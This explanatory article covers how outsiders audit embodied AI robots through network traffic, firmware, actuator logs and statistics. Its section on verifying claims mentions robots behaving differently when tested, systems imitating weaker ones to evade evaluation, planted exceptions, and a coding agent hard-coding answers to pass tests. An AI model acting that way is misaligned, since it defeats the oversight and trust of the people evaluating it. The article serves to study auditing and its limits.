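# Auditing robots from the outside through network traffic, firmware and actuator logs

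## What an outside auditor of a robot can see

An outside auditor examines a robot without the manufacturer's cooperation and without analysing the neural network that controls it. The auditor instead studies the data the robot exchanges over a network, the software on its chips, the record of what its motors did, and its visible movements. Researchers have long examined connected home devices such as cameras and smart speakers in this way. Robots that walk around and pick things up raise the same questions about data, as well as a new one about why they moved as they did.

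The robots discussed here are embodied AI systems, machines with sensors and motors in which a trained model chooses at least some of the actions. Engineers call that model the policy, and it turns sensor readings and an instruction into actions. A policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements is a vision-language-action model. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in this field, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "embodied AI" for agents whose learned intelligence works in a closed loop with its surroundings. This definition excludes many robots, including factory arms that repeat a fixed programme and machines that a person steers from a distance.

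### One command, from the microphone to the motors

Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a humanoid robot to carry the bowls to the counter. The robot's microphones pick up the instruction and its cameras capture the scene. The product page for 1X's home humanoid, *NEO*, lists four microphones and two 8.85-megapixel cameras running at 90 frames a second.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the model that drives the company's humanoid robots, which consists of three neural networks running at different speeds. The slowest, System 2, interprets the scene and language and passes a goal, encoded as a set of numbers, to System 1. System 1 combines that goal with camera images, fingertip touch readings and the current position of every joint, and outputs a target for each joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.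 It is a small network, with 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to Figure, it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written control code.

When a robot is given a task involving bowls, the command that reaches its motors no longer refers to the bowls. Logs recorded at that level contain angles and currents, so an auditor has to infer the task from them.

A robot's motors and joints also send back data. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the exchange for one robot hand, the XHAND 1. The controlling computer sends joint targets, torque limits and settings for how stiffly each joint should correct an error. The hand returns joint positions, motor current, temperature and error status, plus contact readings if the buyer has fitted the optional fingertip sensors. Without those sensors, the current gives some idea of how hard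 a finger is working, but not of where it touches an object.

The monograph also argues that a separate safety layer on the robot must be able to reject what the policy proposes, for example when a joint nears its limit or a force passes a threshold. In a robot built this way, the arm's movement can differ from the policy's output, so the monograph distinguishes actions that software has generated, sent, received or acknowledged from actions that the body has carried out. An auditor needs to know which of these a log records.

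In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, low-level wiring such as the CAN bus, which is also used in cars, connects the motors and sensors to the operating software. Above that, middleware passes messages between programs. Many robots use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, as their middleware. Other channels connect the robot to the maker's cloud and carry remote services, software updates and telemetry, the status data that a device sends to its maker.

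*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots of this kind, divides the whole path into seven parts: perception, planning, policy, motion control, execution, middleware and the supporting infrastructure outside the robot. An outsider can observe mainly the ends of this path. Anyone can speak to the robot and watch it move, and whoever runs the local network can watch the link to the cloud. Seeing the middle requires opening the machine or its software.

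### Where the policy runs, and who else may be in control

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes three ways to do all of that computing: compress the policy until it fits on the robot, run it in a data centre, or divide it between the two. Large models are easier to run in a data centre. OpenVLA, a published vision-language-action model, has about 7 billion parameters, while a lightweight action predictor that runs in real time on a robot has 7.4 million. But a fast control loop leaves only tens of milliseconds for each step, and a round trip to the cloud averages about 100. At Helix 02's rates, the robot would need 20 sets of joint targets and 100 rounds of motor commands during one such trip. The fast layers therefore have to run on the robot or close to it, while the slow layer that interprets the instruction can run almost anywhere.

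Developers differ in where they run their models. The first version of Helix ran even its slow vision-language model on the robot, seven to nine times a second, according to Figure's *Helix*. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model plans the task and coordinates with a vision-language-action model. A separate on-device version is for robots that must work without a connection.

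*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a policy divided between a cloud server and the robot. The large model runs only on the server. The robot runs an image encoder and a small "action head", which combines fresh images with the latest planning output it has received, even if that output is slightly stale. The robot never waits for the server, so a short break in the connection won't necessarily show up as a pause in its movement.

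The computer controlling the robot may also be in the same room. *SENTINEL* (2025) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid controlled over a cable from a separate graphics processor, which received joint readings 50 times a second. An auditor recording only the laboratory's internet connection would have missed that exchange.

A person may also be controlling the robot remotely. When 1X launched NEO, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced in *NEO Home Robot* that owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through chores it did not know. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO had done none of its tasks autonomously in a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter, and that for complicated chores a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset would get remote access to the robot's body and cameras. The test took place before the first deliveries, due in 2026, and 1X describes NEO as working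 autonomously by default. Owners can also pilot it remotely. The same machine can therefore switch between operating as an embodied AI system and being remote-controlled within a day, and a bystander may not notice the change.

### The network link

Computers send data in packets, which are at most about 1,500 bytes long on most home networks. Each packet has a header with the addresses of the sender and receiver, followed by the content, or payload. The packets that two endpoints exchange in one connection make up a flow. Anyone who controls the router in our kitchen can copy every packet that crosses it without touching the robot.

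An auditor who copies a robot's traffic may be unable to read it, because many devices encrypt their payloads with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also protects web pages. When a connection opens, the two ends agree on secret keys for the encryption, and the robot should check the server's certificate to verify its identity. The metadata remains visible: the addresses at both ends, the size and timing of each packet, and the total volume in each direction. The server's name is often visible too, because the device makes an unencrypted lookup for it or sends it unencrypted while opening the connection.

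An auditor can easily tell some kinds of traffic apart using metadata. NEO's two cameras capture about 1.6 billion pixels a second at full rate, so even a heavily compressed live video feed leaving the house would be far larger than a periodic battery report. The feed would be much harder to distinguish from another large upload, so an auditor who sees several gigabytes go out cannot conclude from the volume alone that they contained camera images.

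The owner's router may also carry only some of a robot's traffic. NEO has Bluetooth and 5G as well as Wi-Fi, and data a robot sends over its own mobile connection never crosses the router. For such a robot, a router log showing little traffic is weak evidence that little data is leaving until the auditor has accounted for the mobile connection.

### The installed software

Firmware is the software on a device: the operating system, the programs, the settings and sometimes the policy's weights. Humanoids resemble other networked computers in this respect. *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), points to their dependence on Linux, ROS and over-the-air updates. An auditor may get a copy from an update file the maker has published or from the robot's storage.

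Settings and scripts are often plain text, but most programs are machine code, the processor instructions that a compiler produces from the engineers' source code. An analyst has to work out from these instructions what the program does, which is slow and can lead to mistakes.

Unlike both of these, weights come as large files of numbers, in which no single line corresponds to a rule such as "stay out of the bedroom". The size of the file is a rough clue to what runs on board. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model of OpenVLA's size takes up 14 gigabytes and the 7.4-million-parameter predictor about 15 megabytes. If the robot's storage holds only a model of about the smaller size, the heavier computing probably happens elsewhere, or the robot does without it. Finding out what the weights make the robot do requires weight-level inspection, which has its own tools.

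Any copy of the firmware also goes out of date. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain abilities with every software update, so an auditor who spends three months analyzing one version may find that the robot now runs another.

### The motion record and the visible movement

An actuator log is a time-stamped record of the commands sent to a robot's motors and of the positions, forces or currents that sensors measured there. The log usually sits inside the robot, so an outsider needs access through something like a maintenance port or an export function. *Physical AI* explains that a camera frame's timestamp may mark the exposure or the later moment of acquisition, and that filtering and transmission add further delay to force readings. Two entries with the same timestamp may therefore describe different instants, which matters when an auditor needs to know whether the hand closed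 before or after it touched something.

Software on the robot writes the log, so a fault in that software, or tampering with it, can corrupt the log. A video camera on a tripod avoids this problem, but it doesn't record forces, currents, commands, or anything the robot's body blocks from view.

An auditor can't tell from either source alone who was in control. A robot's elbow bends through the same 40 degrees whether a policy computed the movement or an employee in a headset made it. Unless the log also records where each command came from, the auditor has to check the network traffic or the software.

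### Levels of access

Security researchers classify examinations by how much of the system the examiner can see. Gong and colleagues define black-box access as access only through controlled inputs and outputs, such as queries or interactions with the robot. Grey-box access exposes some of a component's internal signals, such as the raw scores a model computes before producing its output, but not all the parameters. White-box access covers everything, including the model's architecture, parameters and training method.

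Giving a kitchen robot commands and filming the result is black-box work. Copying packets at the router is close to black-box work, although the examiner sends the robot no commands and instead records a by-product of its internal workings. Taking firmware apart reveals more of the internals, and so does running a probe, a small program inside the robot that records, for example, messages before they are encrypted. An outside examination of the Unitree G1 in 2025 used both methods. Both go beyond black-box work, even without the maker's cooperation, because the examiner looks at internals. A second auditor with only a router could not repeat the work.

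Gong and colleagues grade access component by component, which is useful because the same audit can be white-box for a settings file, grey-box for the internal messages and black-box for the policy. Access is also separate from how much the maker helps. A company might hand over many documents but no weights, while a stranger might find the weights in a public update file.

### Who carries out such audits

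University groups publish a good deal of this work. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici of Ben-Gurion University in Israel built a scoring method from 39 known attacks and 35 defences and applied it to three robots: Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit. The robots scored between 39.9% and 79.5% for security maturity. Surve and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers attacked robots running ROS and identified 114 security issues across 15 platforms. Academics need results that others can compare, so they tend to favour questions with numerical answers. A maturity score helps a buyer choose between robots, but it does not show where a particular robot sends its video.

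Security firms have experience taking devices apart, but they also sell assessments and protective products, so an alarming finding also serves as advertising. This is a reason to ask for the packet captures and firmware version behind a headline, though it doesn't mean the finding is wrong.

A transport operator with a fleet of connected buses or driverless shuttles, by contrast, owns the vehicles and can test one with its communication links cut. It most wants to know whether the supplier could remotely stop a vehicle in service. Its timetable or its contract with that supplier may limit how much it publishes.

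Gong and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which a robot crushed a South Korean worker to death at a vegetable-packing plant. After such an accident, an investigator needs to know the order of events to a fraction of a second: what the sensors registered, which command followed, and whether a person sent it. The investigator has little interest in where the robot sends its telemetry on an ordinary day. Investigators with legal powers can sometimes compel the maker to hand over its logs, but the examination is then no longer an outside audit in the strict sense.

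## Which claims about a robot can be verified by observation

The same month of recordings can settle one question about a robot and provide little evidence about another, so it helps to sort the claims before weighing the evidence. An accident investigator asks about one event, a bus operator asks what a supplier could do, and a family with a robot in the kitchen may want to know that no video ever leaves the house.

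### Kinds of claim

The easiest claim to establish is that something happened. Suppose a robot's maker promises that camera images stay on the robot. A single recording of the robot sending them to a server refutes that promise, even if the robot never does it again. The recording has to show the images themselves, which an auditor might capture with a probe inside the robot. Packets that only look like video are weaker evidence, because traffic classifiers sometimes mistake other traffic for video.

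The claim that a robot never sends video is hard to verify by observation, because it covers every day the robot operates, including days nobody records. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same point about testing AI behaviour in general: one counterexample refutes a claim about what a system always does, but no finite set of passed tests proves it.

Sometimes an auditor can support a "never" claim by showing that the machine has no way to do the thing. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and its region, tested two buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the buses' cameras have no internet connection and concludes that there is no risk of them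 transmitting video. That argument depends on how the buses are built, so it also covers days when the auditor recorded nothing. It won't work for a humanoid that sends camera images to a cloud model in normal operation.

Ruter also found that Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over a mobile connection, and so could in theory stop the bus. The finding doesn't show whether Yutong has ever done this or means to. ScandAsia notes that Yutong already had legitimate access to those systems for maintenance. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that updates need the operator's explicit approval and don't affect vehicle control. The approval rule is a promise about how Yutong uses its access, so it is compatible with Ruter's finding. The statement about vehicle control is harder to reconcile with the finding, but an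 engineer with a bus could check what the connection reaches.

It can also be hard to tell from video whether a decision came from the robot, a cloud server or a person. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a Tesla humanoid that was handing out water bottles at an event in Miami when it knocked some over, moved both hands up toward its head and fell backward. People online guessed that a remote operator had been taking off a headset. Remote operators had apparently controlled some of Tesla's robots at an event the year before, although Elon Musk described a later martial-arts video as "AI, not tele-operated". Tesla has also trained its robots with workers wearing headsets and motion-capture suits. A policy trained that way could conceivably have learned the gesture, so the Miami video is consistent with either remote control or autonomous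 operation.

Even opening a robot may not show whether a person is controlling it. When the Chinese company XPeng presented its humanoid IRON in November 2025, staff cut it open on stage to prove that nobody was inside, as Live Science reported. According to Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot*, the cut exposed wiring and joints in the leg, and sceptics then suggested the suit held a person with a prosthetic leg. The cut also could not have shown whether somebody was steering the robot from another room. Cutting a robot's communication links is a better test. If the robot then carries out a new instruction, nobody outside is steering it and the necessary computing is on board. If it stops, the result is ambiguous, because a maker may programme a robot to stop whenever it loses its connection.

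To verify which software a robot was running, an auditor needs evidence tied to a particular time. Suppose a robot drops a pan on Saturday and an auditor copies its firmware on Monday. The copy shows what was installed on Monday. To connect it to the accident, the auditor also needs something like a version number in Saturday's log, or attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from a device about which software it is running. Video of the accident helps little, because two versions can move the arm in the same way.

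Claims about why a robot acted, such as "it has no hidden aim", are the hardest to verify. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) helps explain why by proving that outward behaviour can show that a system distinguishes between two things, but not that it is unable to. A robot that obeys its owner and ignores guests can evidently tell them apart, while one that obeys everyone may lack that ability or may not be using it. Likewise, if a robot behaves the same during tests and on ordinary days, that doesn't show that it can't tell them apart.

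### From a quiet recording to an assurance

An auditor who records a home robot's network traffic for a month and sees no video leave needs five premises to justify telling buyers that this model doesn't send any.

The first assumption is that the auditor watched every channel that could have carried video. Auditors can overlook channels. The Yutong bus connected through a Romanian SIM card, so a recorder on the depot's Wi-Fi would have missed its traffic. The best safeguard is to open the machine, list its radios and ports, and control all of them. Ruter found only one route between the outside world and the bus's critical functions, which made the bus easy to isolate. Mahran shows that an added monitor improves an evaluation only if it separates cases that the existing monitors cannot, so a recorder on the mobile link might help where a second one on the same router would not.

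The auditor also assumes that the recorded robot is like the ones buyers will get, but a maker can send different software to different countries or customers, and may specially prepare a unit it lends to a reviewer. Buying several robots from ordinary shops and comparing their installed software removes most of this uncertainty, though servers can still send different commands to identical machines. The uncertainty matters more for some findings than others. A SIM card found in one bus is probably in others of the same model because it is part of the design, but a month in which one robot sends no video is much weaker evidence about the rest.

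The test conditions also have to resemble ordinary use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip. A robot tested in a tidy laboratory kitchen has the same problem in a home with a toddler. More tests may not fix this, since, as *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* argues, nobody has a meaningful measure of how much of an AI system's possible behaviour a set of tests has covered. The auditor can respond by recording robots during ordinary use in ordinary homes and limiting the claim to homes of that kind, which seems right even though the narrower claim is less impressive to advertise.

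The fourth premise is that the software will stay the same. This is fairly safe for the VDL bus, which cannot receive updates over the air, but the Yutong bus and many robots can. Ruter's answer is to delay signals to the bus so that updates can be examined before they arrive. Auditors can also repeat their tests after each update, but detecting modest changes takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 independent trials of each, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

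Finally, the robot must not behave differently because it is being tested. Real machines have done this, and the shielded room used to satisfy the first premise makes it more likely, because the lack of a mobile signal is a strong clue that a test is under way. Mahran proves that if a system imitates a weaker one exactly, no evaluator who sees only its behaviour can detect the imitation. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows that passing a finite test puts no limit on what an attacker with continuing access can do afterwards, and recommends monitoring that continues into use. This is the best available response, because if any day might be recorded, a robot that behaves well whenever it might be watched has to behave well all the time. However, monitoring may catch the first harmful act only after it has happened.

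### What silence is worth in numbers

Even if all five premises hold, a recording with no video traffic only puts an upper bound on how often the robot sends video. Let p be the chance that the robot sends video during one trial, such as a five-minute chore. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no video in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the largest p that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no video in all n trials.

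If a behaviour never appears in n independent observations of a robot, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability per observation is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is a case of the exact limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for medical trials in which nobody has suffered a given side effect. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication. They credited it to Hanley and gave it for samples above 30.

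After 300 quiet trials, the limit at 95% confidence is just under 1%. This means that a robot with a higher rate would produce such a quiet run less than one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance the robot is safe. Shorter tests give much looser limits, which *Physical AI* puts at 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. An auditor who accepts 90% confidence needs fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies without looking inside them, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough for a 5% limit at that level.

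With a limit of 1% of chores, a robot that does 20 chores a day could still send video about once every five days.

Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. In Srivastava's analysis, if a share ε of situations triggers a behaviour, the chance that m random trials include at least one such situation is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. If a robot does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 situations, an auditor who runs 300 random trials has about a 3% chance of seeing it.

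If a dangerous situation arises in a fraction ε of trials, an auditor needs ln(1/0.05)/ε trials for a 95% chance of meeting it. When ε is 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 trials. At five minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours, or more than three months of testing around the clock. A maker with 1,000 robots in homes, each doing 30 chores a day, would reach 30,000 chores in one day, and its robots would meet the situation about three times. A maker that collects and reads its fleet's logs can therefore find rare dangers that no single laboratory is likely to find. A large group of owners who pooled their recordings could, in principle, do the same.

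All of this assumes independent trials, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. For example, a robot might upload its video once a week, on Sunday night. An auditor who records 300 five-minute chores back to back covers 25 of the week's 168 hours. If the recording starts at a random time, it has about a 15% chance of including the upload. Dividing the same 25 hours into 3,000 half-minute trials would make the calculated limit ten times tighter without adding any evidence.

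The detection method also matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a robot audit. If an auditor's method detects only half of all video uploads, 300 trials with no detected uploads support an upper limit of about 2% on the upload rate, instead of 1%.

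### Two robots that pass every test

Two home robots with different policies can behave identically throughout an audit. For example, a red robot might slow down near any person, while a blue robot with an identical body slows down only near people who are upright. If auditors gave both robots the same instructions in the same rooms for a year, but never tested them near anyone lying on the floor, their packets could match in size and timing and their joints could move through the same angles.

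The auditors can't tell the robots apart from these records. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses the same problem in language models. When different hypotheses about a system's aims predict the same observations, tests can narrow the possibilities to a set of systems but can't identify which one is being tested. In our example, adding a test with someone on the floor would distinguish the red robot from the blue one, but other pairs of robots would still differ only in situations the tests didn't cover.

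A related mathematical result concerns automata, idealised machines that move between internal states as they receive inputs. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* states that if the number of states is unknown, no algorithm can identify every automaton by experiment, although many can be identified. After any finite experiment, a larger machine could have produced the same outputs and still behave differently at the next step. A robot's policy is far more complicated than a textbook automaton, and the auditor rarely knows a useful upper limit on its complexity.

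Suppose someone lies down and the blue robot fails to slow. The auditors have found the fault, but they still don't know its cause. The training data may have contained nobody on the floor, or someone may have planted the exception. Santos-Grueiro draws a similar distinction between a system whose good behaviour in tests fails to carry over to use and one that switches its behaviour to serve a different objective. The two look alike during the tests. The danger to the person on the floor is the same either way, but the repair depends on the cause. More training examples might fix an oversight, whereas a planted exception would be a reason to search for others.

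Ordinary systems are often easier to tell apart than the red and blue robots, whose outward records are all identical in the thought experiment. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, describes two coding agents that pass all the same tests. One hard-codes answers for the failing cases and the other fixes the bug, so their scores are equal, but anyone who reads the code can see the difference. Two robots that both clear a table may also differ in their motion records, for instance if one reaches for memorised positions after somebody has moved the plates.

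Many safety rules concern only outward behaviour, such as keeping a metre away from people, and an auditor can check these without knowing why the robot follows them. *ROVER* (2025) uses only observed runs to check whether a robot policy's movements over time meet set requirements, and it measures the margin by which each run met them. If two robots would act alike in every situation they will ever meet, their owners lose nothing by being unable to tell them apart.

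The difference starts to matter when the robots move somewhere new, such as a care home where people fall, or when a single failure could kill someone. The owner can then look for evidence inside the policy, or choose a robot too light and weak to do serious harm, whatever its policy.

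## What destinations, volumes and timing reveal

Researchers developed their methods for measuring connected devices by testing cameras, speakers, televisions and kettles, and only occasionally a robot. The methods also work on robots because they require only a device's packets, but the findings may not apply, since a light bulb has little data to send and a humanoid carries cameras into every room.

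Ren, Dubois and colleagues (2019), in *Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices*, set a pattern that later studies have followed. (IoT, the "Internet of Things", means everyday objects with a network connection.) They bought 46 devices in American shops and 35 in British ones, and installed them in a laboratory in each country. Both labs had 26 of the models, so the 81 devices covered 55 models.

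### Recording a device from setup to removal

In each lab, a Linux server connected the devices to the internet. Every packet to or from a device had to pass through this server, where a capture program saved a copy in that device's file. The researchers did not modify the devices.

The researchers then used the devices according to a script. A phone made programmed taps in the maker's app, and a loudspeaker played synthetic voice commands so that both labs used the same words in the same voice. The researchers let each device run for two minutes before an interaction, to keep start-up traffic out of the recording, and kept recording for at least 5 to 15 seconds afterwards. They labelled each recording with the action. Without such labels, an auditor can only guess what caused a burst of packets.

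Scripts repeated most interactions at least 30 times. People did the rest, including those involving heating elements, by hand at least three times. With tests of what each device sent when switched on, this came to 34,586 experiments in a month. The team also recorded the devices for about eight hours a night for a week, while nobody was using them. It also let 36 people use the American lab, which looked like a studio flat, for six months.

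A survey of this research, *Analyzing Consumer IoT Traffic from Security and Privacy Perspectives* (2024), pointed out that many studies covered European and American devices and neglected Asia. Jin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, recorded 108 hours of traffic from 77 devices sold in China under 38 brands. One device was a robot cleaner. They divided a device's life into setup, interaction, idle time and deletion, when the owner unlinks the device from the app and restores its factory settings. One script prompted the experimenter to carry out each operation and logged its start and end times, which a second script used to split the recording.

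Recording devices throughout their lives showed how their traffic changed. During setup, many of the devices that sent data abroad used a range of foreign services, while idle devices mostly checked the time. Yang, Kuzniar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Security Facets of IoT Device Setup*, tested only setup on twenty devices and found that some could expose the home's Wi-Fi credentials. An auditor who starts recording after setup misses all of this. Jin and colleagues also recorded ten devices before and after a firmware update. The destinations hardly changed, but the encryption improved, and three devices replaced their makers' own protocols with TLS.

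Measurements in real homes cover combinations of devices that laboratories are unlikely to buy. In CE Pro's *New Research Uncovers Litany of Privacy/Security Issues in Consumer IoT Devices*, a researcher on one such study says the team found devices exposing at least one identifier, such as a hardware address or a unique device name, in thousands of homes. Companies can combine these identifiers to work out which devices a household owns and where the household is. Girish et al. (2023) examined how devices broadcast such information to one another inside the home. A recorder that copies only the traffic to and from the internet misses those broadcasts, which Ren and colleagues left out of their analysis.

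### From an address to a company

A packet carries a server's numerical address, but the auditor wants to know who runs the server. Ren and colleagues first checked the traffic for a lookup in which the device had requested that address by server name. If they found no such lookup, they searched for a server name in the unencrypted opening of the connection. They then used public registration records to match the name to an organisation. If that didn't work, they used the registered owner of the address.

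They then sorted the organisations into first, support and third parties. A first party is the maker or a related company that runs the device's functions, a support party provides computing or network services, and a third party is anyone else, such as an advertiser.

Of the 81 devices, 72 contacted at least one organisation other than their maker. Nearly every television contacted Netflix, although nobody had set up a Netflix account on any of them. Thirty-one of the American devices contacted an Amazon server, largely because many makers rent computing from Amazon. The address of a rented server shows who owns it but not who rents it.

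Jin and colleagues used the same three categories but identified support parties from the makers' privacy policies, and counted any company not listed there as a third party. Their Chinese devices averaged 1.71 third parties each, compared with 0.15 for the American devices in the earlier study. Some of that gap may reflect incomplete privacy policies rather than different behaviour.

Jin and colleagues report that 99.75% of the traffic stayed in China, but the figure in their comparison with other regions is 97%, and they don't explain the difference. By either figure, far more traffic stayed local than in the British lab, where they report that about 70% left the region.

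A small share of total traffic can still come from many devices, though, because cameras send far more than sensors or plugs. Of the 77 devices, 32 sent something abroad. The whole dataset is 3 gigabytes, so even 0.25% of it is 7.5 megabytes, enough for a few dozen small photographs. However, most of the foreign services were routine ones for looking up server names or checking the time.

The exact percentages also depend on how researchers locate a server. Jin and colleagues used an online service that assigns addresses to countries. Ren and colleagues checked public databases of this kind by hand and found them highly inaccurate, so they used a tool that also traces the route packets take.

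The auditor's location can matter too. Ren and colleagues routed each lab's traffic through the other lab's country. A Xiaomi rice cooker in Boston normally contacted Alibaba's cloud, but when it appeared to be in Britain it also contacted Kingsoft, another Chinese company. Televisions changed the programmes and services they displayed. An audit of a robot in one country may therefore miss servers that the same model contacts in another.

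### Volume and timing

Destinations show who receives data, while volume and timing can show when a device did something. *Blocking without Breaking* (Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues, 2021) used traffic volume to detect automatically whether a smart speaker had answered a question. It measured the busiest 20 seconds of traffic from an Amazon Echo Dot to one group of Amazon servers. The peak was at most 8.9 kilobytes a second when nobody had asked anything and at least 15.5 when a synthetic voice asked for the capital of Italy, so the paper set the threshold halfway between, at about 12.2. The gap for a Google Home speaker was proportionally much narrower, from 41.7 to 50.5 kilobytes a second, and a modest increase in the speaker's background traffic could close it.

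Traffic is most suspicious when a device should be idle. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on their labelled recordings to recognise single actions (the next section explains how), then ran it on recordings of idle devices. In 28 hours, it flagged 1,845 occasions when a Zmodo video doorbell's traffic resembled the traffic it produces when someone moves in front of it.

Some alarms had ordinary explanations. A sous-vide cooker in the British lab seemed to switch itself on 65 times. Judging by the network logs, its Wi-Fi connection was probably unreliable, and a device that reconnects sends much the same traffic as one that has just started up.

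The researchers also ran the classifier on the six months of ordinary use and tried to reproduce the most sensitive behaviour it flagged. They confirmed that the Zmodo doorbell uploaded pictures whenever someone moved in front of it, a feature they found in no documentation and could not switch off. A Ring doorbell recorded video each time someone walked past, which its maker disclosed only in the fine print of the privacy policy. When the researchers logged in to watch the video, they learned that access cost an extra monthly fee. They never established why some cameras seemed to record when nothing was moving, and the classifier may have been wrong.

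### Blocking one destination at a time

An auditor who knows where a device sends data may also want to know which of those destinations it needs. If the device still works with a destination blocked, that destination is probably not essential, according to *Towards Automatic Identification and Blocking of Non-Critical IoT Traffic Destinations* (2020). In that paper, Mandalari and colleagues automated the test for 31 home devices, none of them a robot.

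The researchers first recorded each device in normal use to list its destinations. Then they blocked one destination at the gateway, restarted the device, waited two minutes and triggered a function, such as watching a camera's live stream. A script checked whether the function had worked by comparing a screenshot of the app with a known good one or by looking for a peak in traffic. They repeated this test at least ten times and accepted the result once 80% of attempts agreed.

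If the function worked, they kept the destination blocked while they tested the next one. If it failed, they unblocked the destination and marked it as required. They always allowed name lookups and clock checks, because a device needs the correct time to check whether a certificate has expired.

The repeats matter because the checks can be wrong. Even if a check is wrong one time in five, ten repeats give the wrong verdict less than 0.008% of the time. That figure holds only if the errors are independent, and an hour-long cloud outage could spoil all ten attempts.

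Mandalari and colleagues found that the devices they tested contacted 119 destinations, 62 of which were not required for the function under test. A TP-Link smart plug needed one server to switch on and off but contacted three others. No device needed any of the third-party destinations. When the researchers blocked all the unnecessary destinations for a week, all 217 attempts to use the devices succeeded. The lists of destinations also stayed the same over six months.

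Still, a destination classed as "not required" may serve firmware updates or a function nobody tested. The order of testing can also matter. If either of two servers can do a job, the first one blocked will look unnecessary and the second will look essential. Mandalari and colleagues also note that a maker could defeat the test by programming a device to stop working whenever any of its servers is unreachable.

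### Cloud models and remote operators

Every Amazon-powered speaker in that study needed a particular Amazon server to process voice commands. An Amazon Fire TV contacted the same server but could play YouTube without it. A robot might likewise need a server to understand a new request but not to return to its charger. A claim that a robot works offline therefore means little unless the task is specified.

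Blocking a server also doesn't reveal what the server did. A robot that stops folding laundry when it loses its maker's server may have lost the model that plans its movements or the person steering it, or it may have failed a login check. Traffic patterns may not help much either, because a remote operator and a cloud model both need camera images from the robot and send instructions back. The operator may also connect through the maker's cloud, in which case the destination is the same.

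The published tests described here help only indirectly. Mandalari and colleagues show that voice assistants depended on the cloud. A robot that takes spoken instructions could plausibly depend on it too, but robot makers can now run large models on board. Ruter's test of buses isolated from outside signals concerned the supplier's access to the vehicles. Those buses have drivers, so the test is of little use for judging whether a humanoid can make decisions without a remote server.

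Makers' own statements fill some of the gap. 1X has announced that its staff can guide NEO through chores it doesn't know. A company selling an autonomous robot has little reason to invent human helpers, so the announcement is good evidence that people sometimes control NEO, though it doesn't show how often. Figure's statement that the first Helix ran entirely on the robot is more flattering to the company, so a buyer has more reason to want it tested.

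According to the review *I hate my AI pet with every fiber of my being*, Casio says that its robot pet, Moflin, processes data locally, doesn't understand language, and turns what it hears into unidentifiable data that it uses to recognise its owner's voice. Cutting the pet's connections could show whether it still recognises the voice, but not whether it also sends recordings elsewhere when connected. An auditor could look for evidence of that in its traffic.

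### Reading the payload

An auditor who wants to know what a device sends must first find out whether the payload is encrypted. Ren and colleagues could not classify 46% of the traffic with their software, so they measured how random its bytes looked on a scale from 0 to 1. Encrypted web traffic averaged 0.85 and unencrypted text 0.25, but unencrypted video from a phone scored 0.87 because compression also makes data look random. The measure therefore can't reliably show whether video is encrypted, and video is probably what the owner of a robot with cameras worries about most. The researchers had to recognise video by its format or traffic pattern.

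If the payload is encrypted, an auditor can try to intercept it by placing a computer between the device and its server and giving the device a substitute certificate. A device that checks certificates properly should refuse the connection. If the device accepts the certificate, the auditor can read what it sends.

Ren and colleagues tried this in preliminary work and abandoned it. It usually failed, revealed little when it succeeded, and made some devices malfunction, so the recordings no longer showed normal behaviour.

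Jin and colleagues had more success. Of the 40 devices they tested, 23 accepted a substitute certificate for at least one server, which let the researchers read traffic to 38 of the 106 servers the devices contacted. They found device logs, information about whether a device was linked to an account, and a field they suspected held a secret key. They reported the flaw to the makers and to China's national vulnerability database. They also cite a 2021 study in which 11 of 32 devices were open to the same kind of interception.

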